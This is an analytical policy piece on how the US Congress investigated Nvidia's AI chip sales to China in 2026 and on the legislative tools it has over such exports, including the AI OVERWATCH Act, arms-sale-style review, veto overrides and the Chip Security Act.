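The House created the Select Committee on China in January 2023 and renewed it two years later in section 4(a) of *H. Res. 5* (2025). The committee's original job was to investigate the Chinese Communist Party's economic, technological and security progress. According to the Congressional Research Service, its job now is to recommend policies for countering the party's threats to the United States and its allies and partners. That fits the chip deals well, since one of the main worries about them is what China might obtain through a partner country.

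The committee has 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats, according to the Clerk of the House's *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition*. It can hold hearings and issue subpoenas like a permanent committee, but it has to send its proposals to the committees that can advance bills.

The House resolution that created the committee, *H. Res. 11* (2023), treats it as a committee of the House "for all purposes of law or rule". Moolenaar could use that phrase to claim access to licence files under ECRA. Commerce could reply that the committee has no legislative jurisdiction and so is not one of "appropriate jurisdiction".

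He can avoid the argument by working with Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs House Foreign Affairs. Mast can request the files and put a bill to a vote in his committee. In the Nvidia inquiry, the two chairmen and the senior Democrats on their committees conducted the interviews together. Witnesses therefore had to satisfy both parties, and Foreign Affairs could use their answers directly in legislation.

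The Select Committee has to report its findings by 31 December 2026 and publish them within 30 days. It expires with the current Congress a few days into January unless the new House renews it.

### Three days of questions

In mid-November 2026 the Senate Banking Committee asked Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify in December or face subpoenas (Pringle, 2026, *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*). The House committees questioned Huang first, in private, for more than 11 hours on 1 December. The next day they questioned Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, under oath for nine and a half hours (*Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say*, 2026). On 3 December Huang was the only witness at the Senate committee's public hearing.

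Holding the interviews first let senators ask Huang about things Teter had said the day before. Huang also admitted to senators that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). When Warren accused him of having lied about diversion, he replied that he had stated his honest belief.

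At first, the public knew about the private interviews only from what lawmakers said after leaving them. The House committees released Huang's transcript on 4 December and Teter's on 7 December. Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), an analysis by a little-known research site, compared 32 of the lawmakers' statements with Teter's transcript. It rated 12 accurate and 14 partly right, and found none that the transcript contradicted outright. Three were not in the transcript, and it could not check the other three. So the lawmakers' accounts were fairly reliable but often loosely worded.

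At the hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, demanded that Nvidia preserve all its relevant documents (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The demand may have come too late for some of them, because Huang had told the House that he routinely deleted messages. He could not recall whether he had deleted any messages he had exchanged with Trump or Lutnick, his two main contacts in the administration.

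### Who helped draft the H200 conditions?

The January 2026 rule set public conditions for selling H200s to China, and BIS then added further terms to the licences. Teter told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that, as BIS worked out those terms, Kessler sent him proposed security conditions around early 2026, according to the Republican majority's account, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

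Teter sent draft terms to ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent and asked whether they could comply, as AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026) reported from the transcript. The companies raised concerns and suggested changes, and Teter combined their comments. At Kessler's request, he then joined a call with several government departments to explain the companies' position.

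The committee's Republicans presented this as Chinese military companies helping to write American security conditions. A more charitable explanation is that BIS needs to know whether a data centre can meet a condition, because a licence that no customer can use would in effect be a ban.

But the buyers had an interest in weaker conditions, and so did Nvidia, which passed on their views. It is also odd that ByteDance could comment on a draft when the American public can't read the final version. Lawmakers have not said which changes BIS accepted. They could find out by requesting the drafts and comments under ECRA.

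Teter also testified that he was not aware of any checks by Nvidia inside China to confirm that authorised customers were using the delivered H200s. His testimony confirms that the customer conditions depended heavily on trust. It does not show that Nvidia broke the January rule, which did not require such checks.

He said Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to sell H200s through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix. When lawmakers asked about press reports that the two might be fronts for smuggling, Teter questioned whether it mattered if chips were diverted within China. Such diversion matters under the January rule because many of the military users and listed companies that the rule excludes are in China.

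The committees also learned more about the payments. Nvidia never paid the proposed 15 percent share on the relatively few H20s it shipped. For the H200, Trump considered charges from 5 to 25 percent. Huang told him that 25 percent would make the sales unviable, but Trump chose it anyway, and Nvidia still found buyers.

### Does Nvidia know where its chips are?

Teter said Nvidia does not know the location of every restricted chip it ships abroad, because the chips have no built-in tracking and the company sells them through several channels. Nvidia often knows who buys its chips from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, but it may not know who those buyers' customers are. Cloud companies' customers are even harder to identify.

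Nvidia has enrolled more than 100,000 chips in Fleet Intelligence, its tracking system. That is about a fifth of what the UAE could reportedly import in a year. Teter said the system was not well suited to the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200, so it would be of limited help in China.

Huang named Teter as the person responsible for obeying export law. But Teter said that the compliance team reported to him and that he was not its head, and he agreed with a lawmaker's summary that no single person had been in charge. Huang later also described the work as shared. He told the Senate that Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on export controls.

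Teter and Huang also gave different accounts of Megaspeed. Teter testified that he had ordered Nvidia to stop supplying the company in October 2025, after its staff could not open crates at a site in Malaysia, and that he had told Huang "right away". Huang said he learned the reason only between his two appearances before Congress. Sharpe Research notes that Teter never explicitly said he had given Huang the reason, so both could be telling the truth as they remember it.

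The date of the block matters more for enforcement. The Commerce and Justice Departments had put it in June 2025. If Teter is right, Nvidia could have spent about four more months supplying a company under investigation. Nvidia also did not tell the US government about the block or automatically warn every server maker that used its chips, so a server maker could have sold to Megaspeed without knowing that Nvidia had stopped.

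A reporting requirement could prevent this kind of failure. BIS could require a chipmaker to report within a few days whenever it stops supplying a customer because of suspected diversion, and BIS could then warn other sellers.

### Nvidia's contacts with investigators

In 2025 Teter learned that Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss Singapore's investigation of her. He spoke to Kessler, who he said directed him to the enforcement officials handling such matters. Those officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about a current investigation.

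A Commerce official gave Mollman a somewhat different account, saying that Kessler had not explicitly authorised the contact beforehand. When investigators informed Kessler of the contact, he told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". In either account, the investigators appear to have acted properly. Teter said he did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged Commerce from putting Megaspeed on the Entity List.

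Lawmakers asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted the contact as a favour to Alice Huang, with whom he had a relationship. US officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, a suspicion Beijing rejects. Teter said one "must consider the possibility" that it was a favour, but did not claim to know.

A more serious allegation is that Commerce's Lutnick and Kessler impeded dozens of investigations into suspected chip smuggling. CBS News reported this on 3 December, according to Mollman in *Chris Van Hollen Threatens Commerce Department Funding Over Nvidia Scandal*. Lutnick called the report "fake news", and by 8 December the committees had not established whether it was true.

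Lutnick's testimony could help settle this. He had already postponed one appearance, and he committed to 17 December only after repeated negotiations with Scott, threats of a subpoena and the White House's involvement, according to Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed authorizing Scott to subpoena Lutnick if he failed to appear. The committee agreed by voice vote on 3 December, with no audible opposition.

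On 19 November, two House Democrats, Meeks and Kamlager-Dove, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Nvidia had received any non-public information about the investigation and whether he had discussed Megaspeed with the company. Kessler would probably be the better witness on the details, because he dealt directly with Teter on both the licence conditions and the investigation. Mast has said lawmakers have questions for Kessler too.

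*Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has subpoenaed the company as a witness. A department official said on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. A criminal investigation can hinder a committee's work, because witnesses may decline to answer questions that could incriminate them and prosecutors may ask the committee to wait.

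### Could Congress cut off the money?

On 6 December Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, said he was prepared to withhold money from Commerce over Lutnick's handling of the case. He is in line to chair the Senate subcommittee that writes the department's budget once Democrats take control of both chambers in January. He did not say how much he would withhold, from which programmes, or what Lutnick would have to do to get the money.

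Van Hollen cannot do this alone, because both chambers have to pass a spending bill and the president can veto it. But the administration needs a spending bill too, so Van Hollen would have something to bargain with.

The bigger difficulty is that Commerce's budget includes the money for BIS, and cutting that money would punish the investigators whom Lutnick is accused of obstructing. Congress could instead fund BIS in full and hold back part of the budget for Lutnick's office until he gives the committees the records they want.

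### What changes in January 2027?

The Nvidia inquiry came late. In October 2025, when Cotton asked Commerce to investigate Megaspeed, the House and Senate committees could already call witnesses. They didn't question Huang until 14 months later, when any diverted chips would have been long gone.

The committees can't order BIS to inspect a data centre or Nvidia to track its chips. Nvidia changed its compliance structure under public pressure and could reverse the change. After releasing Teter's transcript, Moolenaar and Mast called for "further investigation as well as stronger export controls", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). They would need legislation to make those controls binding.

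Republicans led this inquiry even though it embarrassed a Republican administration, but party control probably still influenced which deals got attention. None of the five takeaways that the Foreign Affairs majority published from Teter's interview concerned the Gulf, although Democrats had been asking for the text of the UAE agreements and an investigation of the Trump family's business in the region.

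Meeks is in line to chair House Foreign Affairs and could subpoena those texts. If Lutnick refused to hand them over, Meeks would face the same problem with contempt as the Democrats who pursued Ross. A wider inquiry might also lose some Republican support, especially if it focused on the president's family.

In the minority, Republicans will still be able to request licence files under ECRA through their senior member on House Foreign Affairs or Senate Banking. But outstanding House subpoenas expire with the old Congress, and the new majority decides whether to reissue them. In January 2025, for example, Republicans had to reissue subpoenas to two Justice Department tax investigators.

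Scott and Warren have both said they are open to subpoenaing all of Nvidia's directors. Senators have until 10 December to send Huang further written questions, and he has 30 days to reply, so some of his answers may arrive after Democrats take over the committee.

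## Can Congress stop a chip sale?

Congress can stop a particular chip sale only by passing a law against it, which the president can veto. BIS doesn't have to tell Congress before it licenses AI chips for China or the Gulf. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the three export-control bills in the House text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026, would require 30 days' notice of some sales. Its sponsors borrowed the idea from the law on arms exports. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block sales under that law, and none has stopped a sale.

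### How Congress reviews arms sales

Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires the executive to notify Congress before it approves a major arms sale, whether the government sells the weapons itself or licenses a company to export them. The executive must then wait 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and some other allies, according to Khawam. During that time, Congress can stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval. The president can skip the wait by certifying that an emergency requires an immediate sale.

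Most of the bargaining happens before the formal notice. The State Department tells the committees about a planned sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days ahead. Committee staff ask for classified briefings and look into who will use the weapons. The chair or senior minority member of a committee can object by placing a "hold" on the sale, and State generally doesn't send the formal notice until it has settled the matter with that member.

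A hold has no legal force, but both branches have reasons to respect it. The executive avoids a public argument that could embarrass the buyer, and Congress gets some influence without a floor vote on every sale. The executive also risks new legislation if it goes too far in bypassing Congress. After the first Trump administration used an emergency power to bypass the review for Saudi arms sales in 2019, members of both parties threatened to abolish that power. In February 2025, the second Trump administration went ahead with notices for $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee hold. The committee's only recourse was to seek a joint resolution.

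### Why a committee cannot have a veto

Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot let House Foreign Affairs or Senate Banking reject a chip licence by committee vote, although that would be simpler. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge had allowed him to remain in the United States. The law let either chamber of Congress overturn such decisions, and the House overturned this one in 1975.

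The Court held that the House had used legislative power, because its vote changed Chadha's legal rights. Congress can use that power only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A committee is only part of one chamber, so a committee veto fails the same test.

The arms-export law had a similar defect. It let both chambers block a sale by a resolution that never went to the president. In 1986 Congress required a joint resolution instead, which made the procedure constitutional but much weaker.

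The Court did not object to laws that make officials report a decision to Congress and wait before acting on it. Congress can therefore require notice of a chip licence and a 30-day pause, but it can't block the licence without passing a law.

### The votes needed to override a veto

A president who has approved a sale will normally veto a resolution against it. Congress then needs two-thirds of those voting in each chamber to override the veto. The table assumes that every seat is filled and every member votes.

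| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 435 | 100 |
| Votes to pass a resolution | 218 | 51 |
| Votes to end a filibuster, if the resolution has no fast-track procedure | None needed | 60 |
| Votes to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Votes that uphold a veto | 146 | 34 |

The president needs to win in only one chamber, so 34 senators can save a sale that the other 501 members of Congress oppose.

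Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, over missiles for Saudi Arabia. The Senate first voted against the sale by 73 to 22, well over the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Ronald Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the package to win senators over. The override vote then failed by one vote, 66 to 34. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Trump vetoed all three, and no override attempt got more than 46 votes in the Senate.

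The 1986 case shows why the House Foreign Affairs Committee's 42 to 2 vote for the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026 is a poor guide to whether Congress would override a veto. Members find it easier to support a right to review sales than to defeat their own party's president on a particular sale. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. With the smallest possible majorities, 218 representatives and 51 senators, they would need 72 House Republicans and 16 Republican senators to override a Trump veto.

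### What BIS would have to tell Congress

Brian Mast introduced the bill in December 2025. He later offered a revised version as an amendment to the House defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 27 June. The amendment would require a licence for any sale of covered chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is located or headquartered in a country of concern. BIS could not instead issue a general licence covering many of these sales at once.

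At least 30 days before approving a licence, the head of BIS would have to send House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking the application and the proposed licence, including every condition. For notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress takes its summer recess, the wait would be 60 days. BIS would also have to certify several things and provide the analysis behind them:

- The licence has verifiable and enforceable ways to ensure that the buyer has not supported, and will not support, the military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities of a country of concern. The US government must have no information suggesting otherwise.
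- The sale will not harm the American defence industry or make chips and their main parts harder for American buyers to get.
- The sale will not reduce the American lead over the buyer's country in installed computing power.
- The sale will not harm national security.

The first of these is much stricter than the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which relies largely on what the exporter certifies about its customer. BIS could hardly make the certification honestly for Tencent, which the Defense Department has identified as a Chinese military company. If officials took the requirement seriously, it would amount to a ban on sales to such buyers. The amendment sets no penalty for a careless certification, and ECRA makes it difficult to challenge one in court. But the committees would have the analysis and could question the official who signed it.

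The public would learn less, because a joint resolution could disclose only the type and quantity of chips and their recipients. Members trying to persuade colleagues to block a sale over a weak licence condition could not include the condition in the resolution.

On 19 November 2026 Mast used his existing powers under ECRA to publish information from Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). His bill would give the committees such information automatically before BIS approved a licence, while they could still try to change it.

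### A month to pass a law

The 30 days would give Congress very little time to enact a resolution that the president opposed. If BIS sent a notice on 1 March 2027, the resolution would have to become law before 31 March. The president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If Congress sent him the resolution on 17 March, he could wait until 29 March to veto it. Both chambers would then have to override the veto by the end of 30 March.

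If Congress missed the deadline, it could still pass an ordinary law to cancel the licence, but by then some of the chips might be in China.

The first version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), at least made a quick vote more likely. In the Senate, it used the procedure for arms sales, which lets senators force a resolution out of committee and pass it by a simple majority. In the House, a resolution would get priority only after the relevant committee approved it, so a committee chairman could still prevent a vote by not taking up the resolution.

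The June amendment left out both procedures. Supporters of a resolution would probably have needed 60 senators just to end debate, and the leaders of either chamber could have declined to schedule a vote. Congress would mainly have had a right to 30 days' notice. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the companion bill that Jim Banks, Elizabeth Warren and four colleagues introduced on 30 April, did not mention a joint resolution in its 30-day waiting provision.

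### Covered and restricted chips

The June amendment divides data-centre chips into two classes. BIS could license "covered" chips for China after notifying Congress, but it would have to refuse every licence for "restricted" ones.

A chip is covered if it falls under the control-list numbers for AI chips or passes any of several technical tests. The first test is a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, which the H200 easily passes. Less powerful chips are covered if they have enough performance for their size, or if their memory bandwidth is at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. The H20 has a TPP of only about 2,400, but it is covered because its bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes per second. Ordinary processors and chips for uses outside data centres are exempt.

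The amendment would restrict any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more. BIS chose the same limit for H200 sales in January 2026, so the amendment would write that policy's upper limit into law. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 is well above it. A chip with a lower TPP can also be restricted if its performance density, roughly its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, is 21 or more.

Limits are stricter for chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026. These are restricted if their total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or at lower levels if their performance density is high enough. Nvidia could keep applying to sell the H200 in China but could not design a new chip of the same power for that market. Without such a provision, it could keep designing chips just below the limit, as it did with the H20.

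Khawam is mostly right that chipmakers could not design future chips around the rules, but the test for new chips leaves out memory bandwidth. A new chip that matched the H20's processing power but had faster memory would be covered, so BIS could license it after 30 days.

### Cancelled licences and a temporary freeze

The June amendment would cancel every existing licence to send covered chips to companies from countries of concern, including licences for their data centres abroad. It could not recover the H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had already received, but it would stop any shipments left on their licences.

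BIS would then have to reject all new applications within one business day until two weeks after Commerce gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The strategy would explain how the United States planned to stay ahead of China, and whether selling chips to China would make it invest less in its own chips. The second question bears directly on David Sacks's argument for the sales.

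The amendment sets no deadline for the strategy, so Commerce could end the freeze early by writing it quickly. But BIS could not change the technical limits for two years after submitting the strategy. After that, it would need the support of a majority of the departments on its Operating Committee and would have to consult Congress 30 days before any change. If Commerce delivered the strategy in February 2027, the limits would stay in place until at least February 2029, after Trump leaves office in January.

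### The exemption for trusted American companies

The bill would also make some exports easier. A "trusted United States person", probably a large cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, could send its own chips, including Blackwells, to most countries without a licence. It would have to keep ownership and control of the chips, and could not send them to Hong Kong, Macau or a country in Group D:5.

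In return, the company would have to meet rules that BIS would write after taking public comment. It would have to protect its sites and chips, control remote access, check its customers, and undergo an audit or attest to its compliance every year. Investors from countries of concern could own no more than 10 percent of it. It also could not put most of its computing power outside the United States, a limit close to the 49 percent cap that John Moolenaar proposed in June 2025.

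Unlike the Gulf agreements, this part of the bill would set public security standards for American companies abroad. But it relies on companies wanting the exemption. Eight American companies can already receive chips in the UAE without a licence under the July 2026 rule, so they would not need the exemption there. It would probably be more useful in Saudi Arabia.

BIS would also have to consider extending the exemption to companies from allied countries. The amendment defines allied countries as those in Country Group A on 1 January 2026. The UAE joined that group only in July, so Emirati companies such as G42 would not qualify.

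### From the first draft to the December agreement

The January 2026 committee version introduced the ban on the most powerful chips. Mast's June amendment had the same main parts. In July, Banks got the bill into the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). House and Senate negotiators then settled on a ban with a time limit.

The agreed version would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for the next 18 months, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Faisal says the ban would last at least 18 months and that Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

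| Version | Blackwells for China | H200s for China | Remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | 30 days' notice, with a fast-track vote to block the sale | The same | Commerce must study it |
| House committee, January 2026 | BIS must refuse | 30 days' notice, and Congress may block the sale | No new licence requirement reported |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | BIS must refuse | 30 days' notice | No new licence requirement in the main provisions |
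| House amendment, June 2026 | BIS must refuse | 30 days' notice, and Congress may block the sale without a fast-track vote | Security standards for trusted companies |
| Agreed version, December 2026 | An 18-month ban | Congress has 30 days to block a licence | Commerce must require a licence |

If the president signed the defence bill at the end of December 2026, the 18-month ban would expire in mid-2028, more than six months before Trump's term ends. The earlier versions would have kept the ban in place for the rest of his term unless Congress changed the law, so the shorter ban is a real concession to the administration, although Congress could extend it.

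The statute would also require a licence for remote access, as BIS's November 2026 rule already does. If the statute is as broad as that rule, it would change little at first, but BIS could no longer drop the requirement by press release, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Commerce would still have to write the details, and it could undermine the requirement by setting a high threshold.

### Would the review cover the Gulf?

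Most complaints about AI chip deals have concerned the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but the June amendment would not require BIS to notify Congress about sales to G42 or Humain. The amendment's countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The secretary of state could add others, but only those that were in Group D:5 on 1 January 2026, which did not include the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

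The first version had a fixed list that also included Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. That version did not cover the Gulf either.

The review depends on the buyer's nationality as well as the destination, so it would cover some sales in the Gulf. The table below shows how the June amendment would apply to six cases.

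| Transaction | What the amendment would require |
|---|---|
| 1,000 H200s for a Chinese company in Shanghai | 30 days' notice to Congress |
| 1,000 H200s for that company's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi | 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Blackwells for the same subsidiary | BIS must refuse |
| 1,000 H200s for an Emirati-owned data centre in Abu Dhabi | No notice to Congress |
| Blackwells that a trusted American company installs in its own Saudi data centre | No notice and no licence for the usual AI chip controls |
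| An Emirati data centre rents its chips to a Chinese company | No notice for the rental |

The December agreement probably has the same gap. Faisal says the ban covers China and "other countries of concern", and neither he nor Shepardson and Freifeld mention notice of sales to the Gulf. The new remote-access requirement could affect data centres there, but that is a matter for BIS licensing, and neither account describes a congressional vote on it.

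The executive must notify Congress of a major missile sale to the UAE, even though the UAE is a partner, and this gives Congress a formal chance to object. Congress has no such chance when the UAE buys enough chips to fill a large data centre. A law modelled more closely on the arms-export law would require notice of sales above a certain size to any country, with shorter waiting periods for close allies.

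Supporters of the bill could reply that extending it to partners would delay hundreds of ordinary sales for little benefit. That is a good reason to exempt small orders. It is less persuasive for a sale of 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, which is big enough to justify 30 days of scrutiny.

### Overturning a rule instead of a sale

Congress could also affect chip sales to the Gulf by rejecting an agency's rule under the Congressional Review Act, which again takes a joint resolution. In the Senate, 30 members can bring the resolution out of committee after 20 days, and a simple majority can pass it without a filibuster. The president can veto it, and, as with an arms sale, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If the resolution becomes law, the agency cannot issue a rule that is "substantially the same" without new authority from Congress.

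ECRA exempts BIS rules from some administrative law, but not from the Congressional Review Act, so Congress can use the Act against them. The Act also covers many kinds of guidance, whatever the agency calls them. In May 2026, for example, GAO found that BIS's press release on the AI Diffusion Rule was a rule under the Act. BIS's guidance on Chinese subsidiaries would probably count too, because it told all exporters how BIS interpreted a licence requirement.

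The Act does not cover licences because it excludes rules of "particular applicability", meaning those that apply only to named parties. This exclusion also covers most "is informed" letters, and BIS might use it to defend a future notice that added one company to the UAE's approved list. The July 2026 rule as a whole would be harder to defend this way because it changed the treatment of an entire country.

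The effect of rejecting a rule depends on what it replaced:

- **The January rule on H200s.** BIS would go back to a presumption of denial for these sales to China.
- **The July rule on the UAE.** The UAE would leave Group A:5, and G42 would need licences again. Congress would have undone the most generous part of the Gulf policy.
- **The November rule on remote access.** The new controls on data centres would disappear and the text of the AI Diffusion Rule would return, which few members want.

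None of these rules had been overturned by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether any member had introduced a resolution against them. Such a resolution was unlikely to succeed because Republicans controlled both chambers, many of them were reluctant to confront Trump directly, and he would probably have vetoed a resolution against his own policy. Presidents have signed such resolutions mostly to cancel their predecessors' rules.

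The new Congress may get another chance, because the Act restarts the review period for rules submitted late in a session. The November rule should qualify, but the July rule is less certain because the cut-off has ranged from June to August in recent election years. A Democratic Senate could then pass a resolution against the UAE rule without any Republican votes, though overriding a veto would still take 67 senators.

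### Whose power is it?

Critics of the AI OVERWATCH Act say it intrudes on the president's authority over foreign affairs. When a social media user described the bill as an attack on presidential authority, Sacks replied, "Correct." The president may want to offer or withhold chips as part of a wider bargain with China, and a public vote in Congress could spoil an agreement before he finishes negotiating it.

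Khawam answers that the president controls exports only because Congress delegated some of its own power over foreign commerce to him. Congress has passed four comprehensive laws on dual-use exports since 1949 and changed the terms each time. No court has struck down the joint-resolution procedure for arms sales, which works the same way as the one Mast proposed.

Congress has also banned exports outright. The arms-export law bars weapons sales to state sponsors of terrorism unless the president grants a waiver. In its defence bill for 1999, Congress moved commercial satellites from Commerce's control to State's stricter system because of worries about technology reaching China. These examples make a constitutional challenge to the chip ban unlikely to succeed.

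About a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on the bill within two days, shortly before the committee vote in January 2026. The bill would not let any single member of Congress approve or block a chip sale, but several of them claimed it would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" sales to China. Mast accused Nvidia of paying for the campaign, but the company has not confirmed any connection.

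### Delay and rigidity

The notice period would add 30 days to a licensing process that can already take more than 90. A notice sent on 9 July would delay approval until 8 August, while one sent a day later would delay it until 8 September. Nvidia and AMD would also have to plan production without knowing whether Congress would intervene.

The delay is a minor drawback for sales to China. Beijing held up H200 deliveries for much longer than a month in 2026, and BIS has little reason to hurry chips to a country it considers a serious security risk. The delay would matter more if Congress extended the review to allies, whose companies might need the chips quickly and could complain that Washington was treating them as suspects.

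The ban on restricted chips raises a bigger problem, because a chip that looks dangerous today may be ordinary in three years. Unlike the arms-export law, the June amendment has no emergency waiver. Khawam thinks the omission is defensible because the ban applies only to adversaries, and he cannot think of an emergency that would require sending China advanced AI chips.

He is less comfortable with the ban itself, because a ban can long outlast the reasons for it. He sees a strong case for putting the most powerful chips through the same notice and review as the H200, a process that can adapt when the threat changes. Review would also let the executive quietly withdraw a proposed sale if Congress objected. The opposing argument is that review would be too weak, because a president who wanted to sell Blackwells to China could veto any resolution against the sale. The record of arms sales supports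 that argument. The 18-month ban in the December agreement is a compromise between the two positions.

### Can holds work for chips?

Khawam's main doubt is about the informal holds that committees place on arms sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act does not create a hold, and he thinks Congress would be wrong to try. A law that made a committee's hold binding could face the same constitutional objection as the veto in *Chadha*. Holds are also useful because they are private and voluntary, which lets both sides compromise without losing face.

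But Khawam writes that legislation "cannot compel good faith", and an administration that opposes the purpose of the review has little reason to cooperate. BIS could send a notice without earlier consultation and issue the licence on the first day the law allowed. Staff would have a month to study the application, get classified briefings and decide whether the conditions were strong enough. If they ran out of time, Congress would have to let the sale through or oppose it without knowing enough.

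The administration's conduct since 2025 gives his pessimism some support. It overrode the hold on arms for Israel and left many of Congress's questions about chips for the UAE unanswered. Still, the committees could hold a hearing during the 30 days, publicize the buyer's record, and threaten to cut BIS's budget or pass tougher legislation. Nvidia might also drop a doubtful customer to spare its executives more questions in Congress.

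Early notice would be most useful when officials were undecided or a licence had a fixable weakness. For example, the committees could see that a proposed licence for a Chinese cloud company did not require inspections, and ask BIS to add them. BIS might well agree, since adding inspections would be a much smaller concession for the administration than abandoning the sale.

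## Can Congress write the safeguards into law?

Congress can require a safeguard by statute, and BIS could not then cancel it by press release or quietly drop it from a licence. The Chip Security Act, the bill that would do most about chips in the Gulf, would make Commerce require ways of checking that chips sold abroad have not been diverted. The House text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026 included it and two other export-control bills, but talks between the House and Senate over the defence bill appeared to collapse the same day.

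### A ban, or an order to write a rule

The simplest statute states the requirement itself, as the AI OVERWATCH Act does with its ban on selling Blackwells to China. Officials would still decide which chips the ban covered and which violations to pursue, but they could not license a banned sale.

Safeguards inside a data centre are harder to write into a statute, because the best method depends on who runs the site and on technology that changes quickly. Congress can instead order an agency to write a rule by a deadline. The agency would then settle the details, and it could weaken the requirement or finish late.

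In most fields, someone harmed by a missed deadline could ask a court to make the agency act, but that would be difficult here. ECRA exempts export controls from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that allows such lawsuits, and the Chip Security Act would extend the exemption to its own requirements. If Commerce missed the deadline, Congress would have to use hearings, the department's budget or another law.

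### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with seven colleagues, including John Moolenaar and the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. On 28 June, Huizenga offered a revised version in the House as an amendment to the defence bill. It is unclear whether the House adopted it, and negotiators may have changed the wording by December.

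Under the June text, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". These destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others Commerce adds.

Despite its name, the mechanism does not have to be part of the chip. Commerce could accept any of these:

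- **Audits or inventories.** Someone would periodically check the chips at the approved site. The text does not specify who.
- **Attestations.** An American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable would periodically confirm that every chip was accounted for. American companies would have to certify that they kept secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal.
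- **Location checks.** Software or firmware (the basic software built into a device) would let a trusted server estimate where the chip was.
- **Other methods.** Commerce could approve anything that gave "significant confidence" that a chip had not been diverted.

The requirement would cover products under 3A090, 4A090 and some related control-list numbers, as well as similar items, if they were designed or marketed for data centres. It would exempt ordinary processors and network switches, and any chip inside the United States. Manufacturers such as TSMC would have no duties for chips that other companies designed.

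The table shows the deadlines if the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026.

| Latest date | What Commerce would have to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Start studying possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 29 July 2027 | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 27 September 2027 | Publish a proposed rule for comment |
| 31 December 2027 | Issue the final rule |
| 31 December 2028 | Report on whether to strengthen the mechanisms, then report again every year for three years |

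If Commerce decided in 2028 that stronger mechanisms were appropriate, it would have up to two more years to require them. The first rule could use only techniques feasible when the bill became law, so a method engineers perfected in mid-2027 might have to wait for this later stage.

Commerce would send its reports to three committees: Senate Banking, House Foreign Affairs, and House Energy and Commerce. The reporting duty on companies is weaker, because the final rule "may" require them to tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when someone has tampered with it. If Commerce left this requirement out, an operator that discovered 50 chips were missing would have no duty under the rule to tell anyone.

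The text also allows but does not require BIS to keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and to demand the information it needs from anyone who designs, sells or guards the chips.

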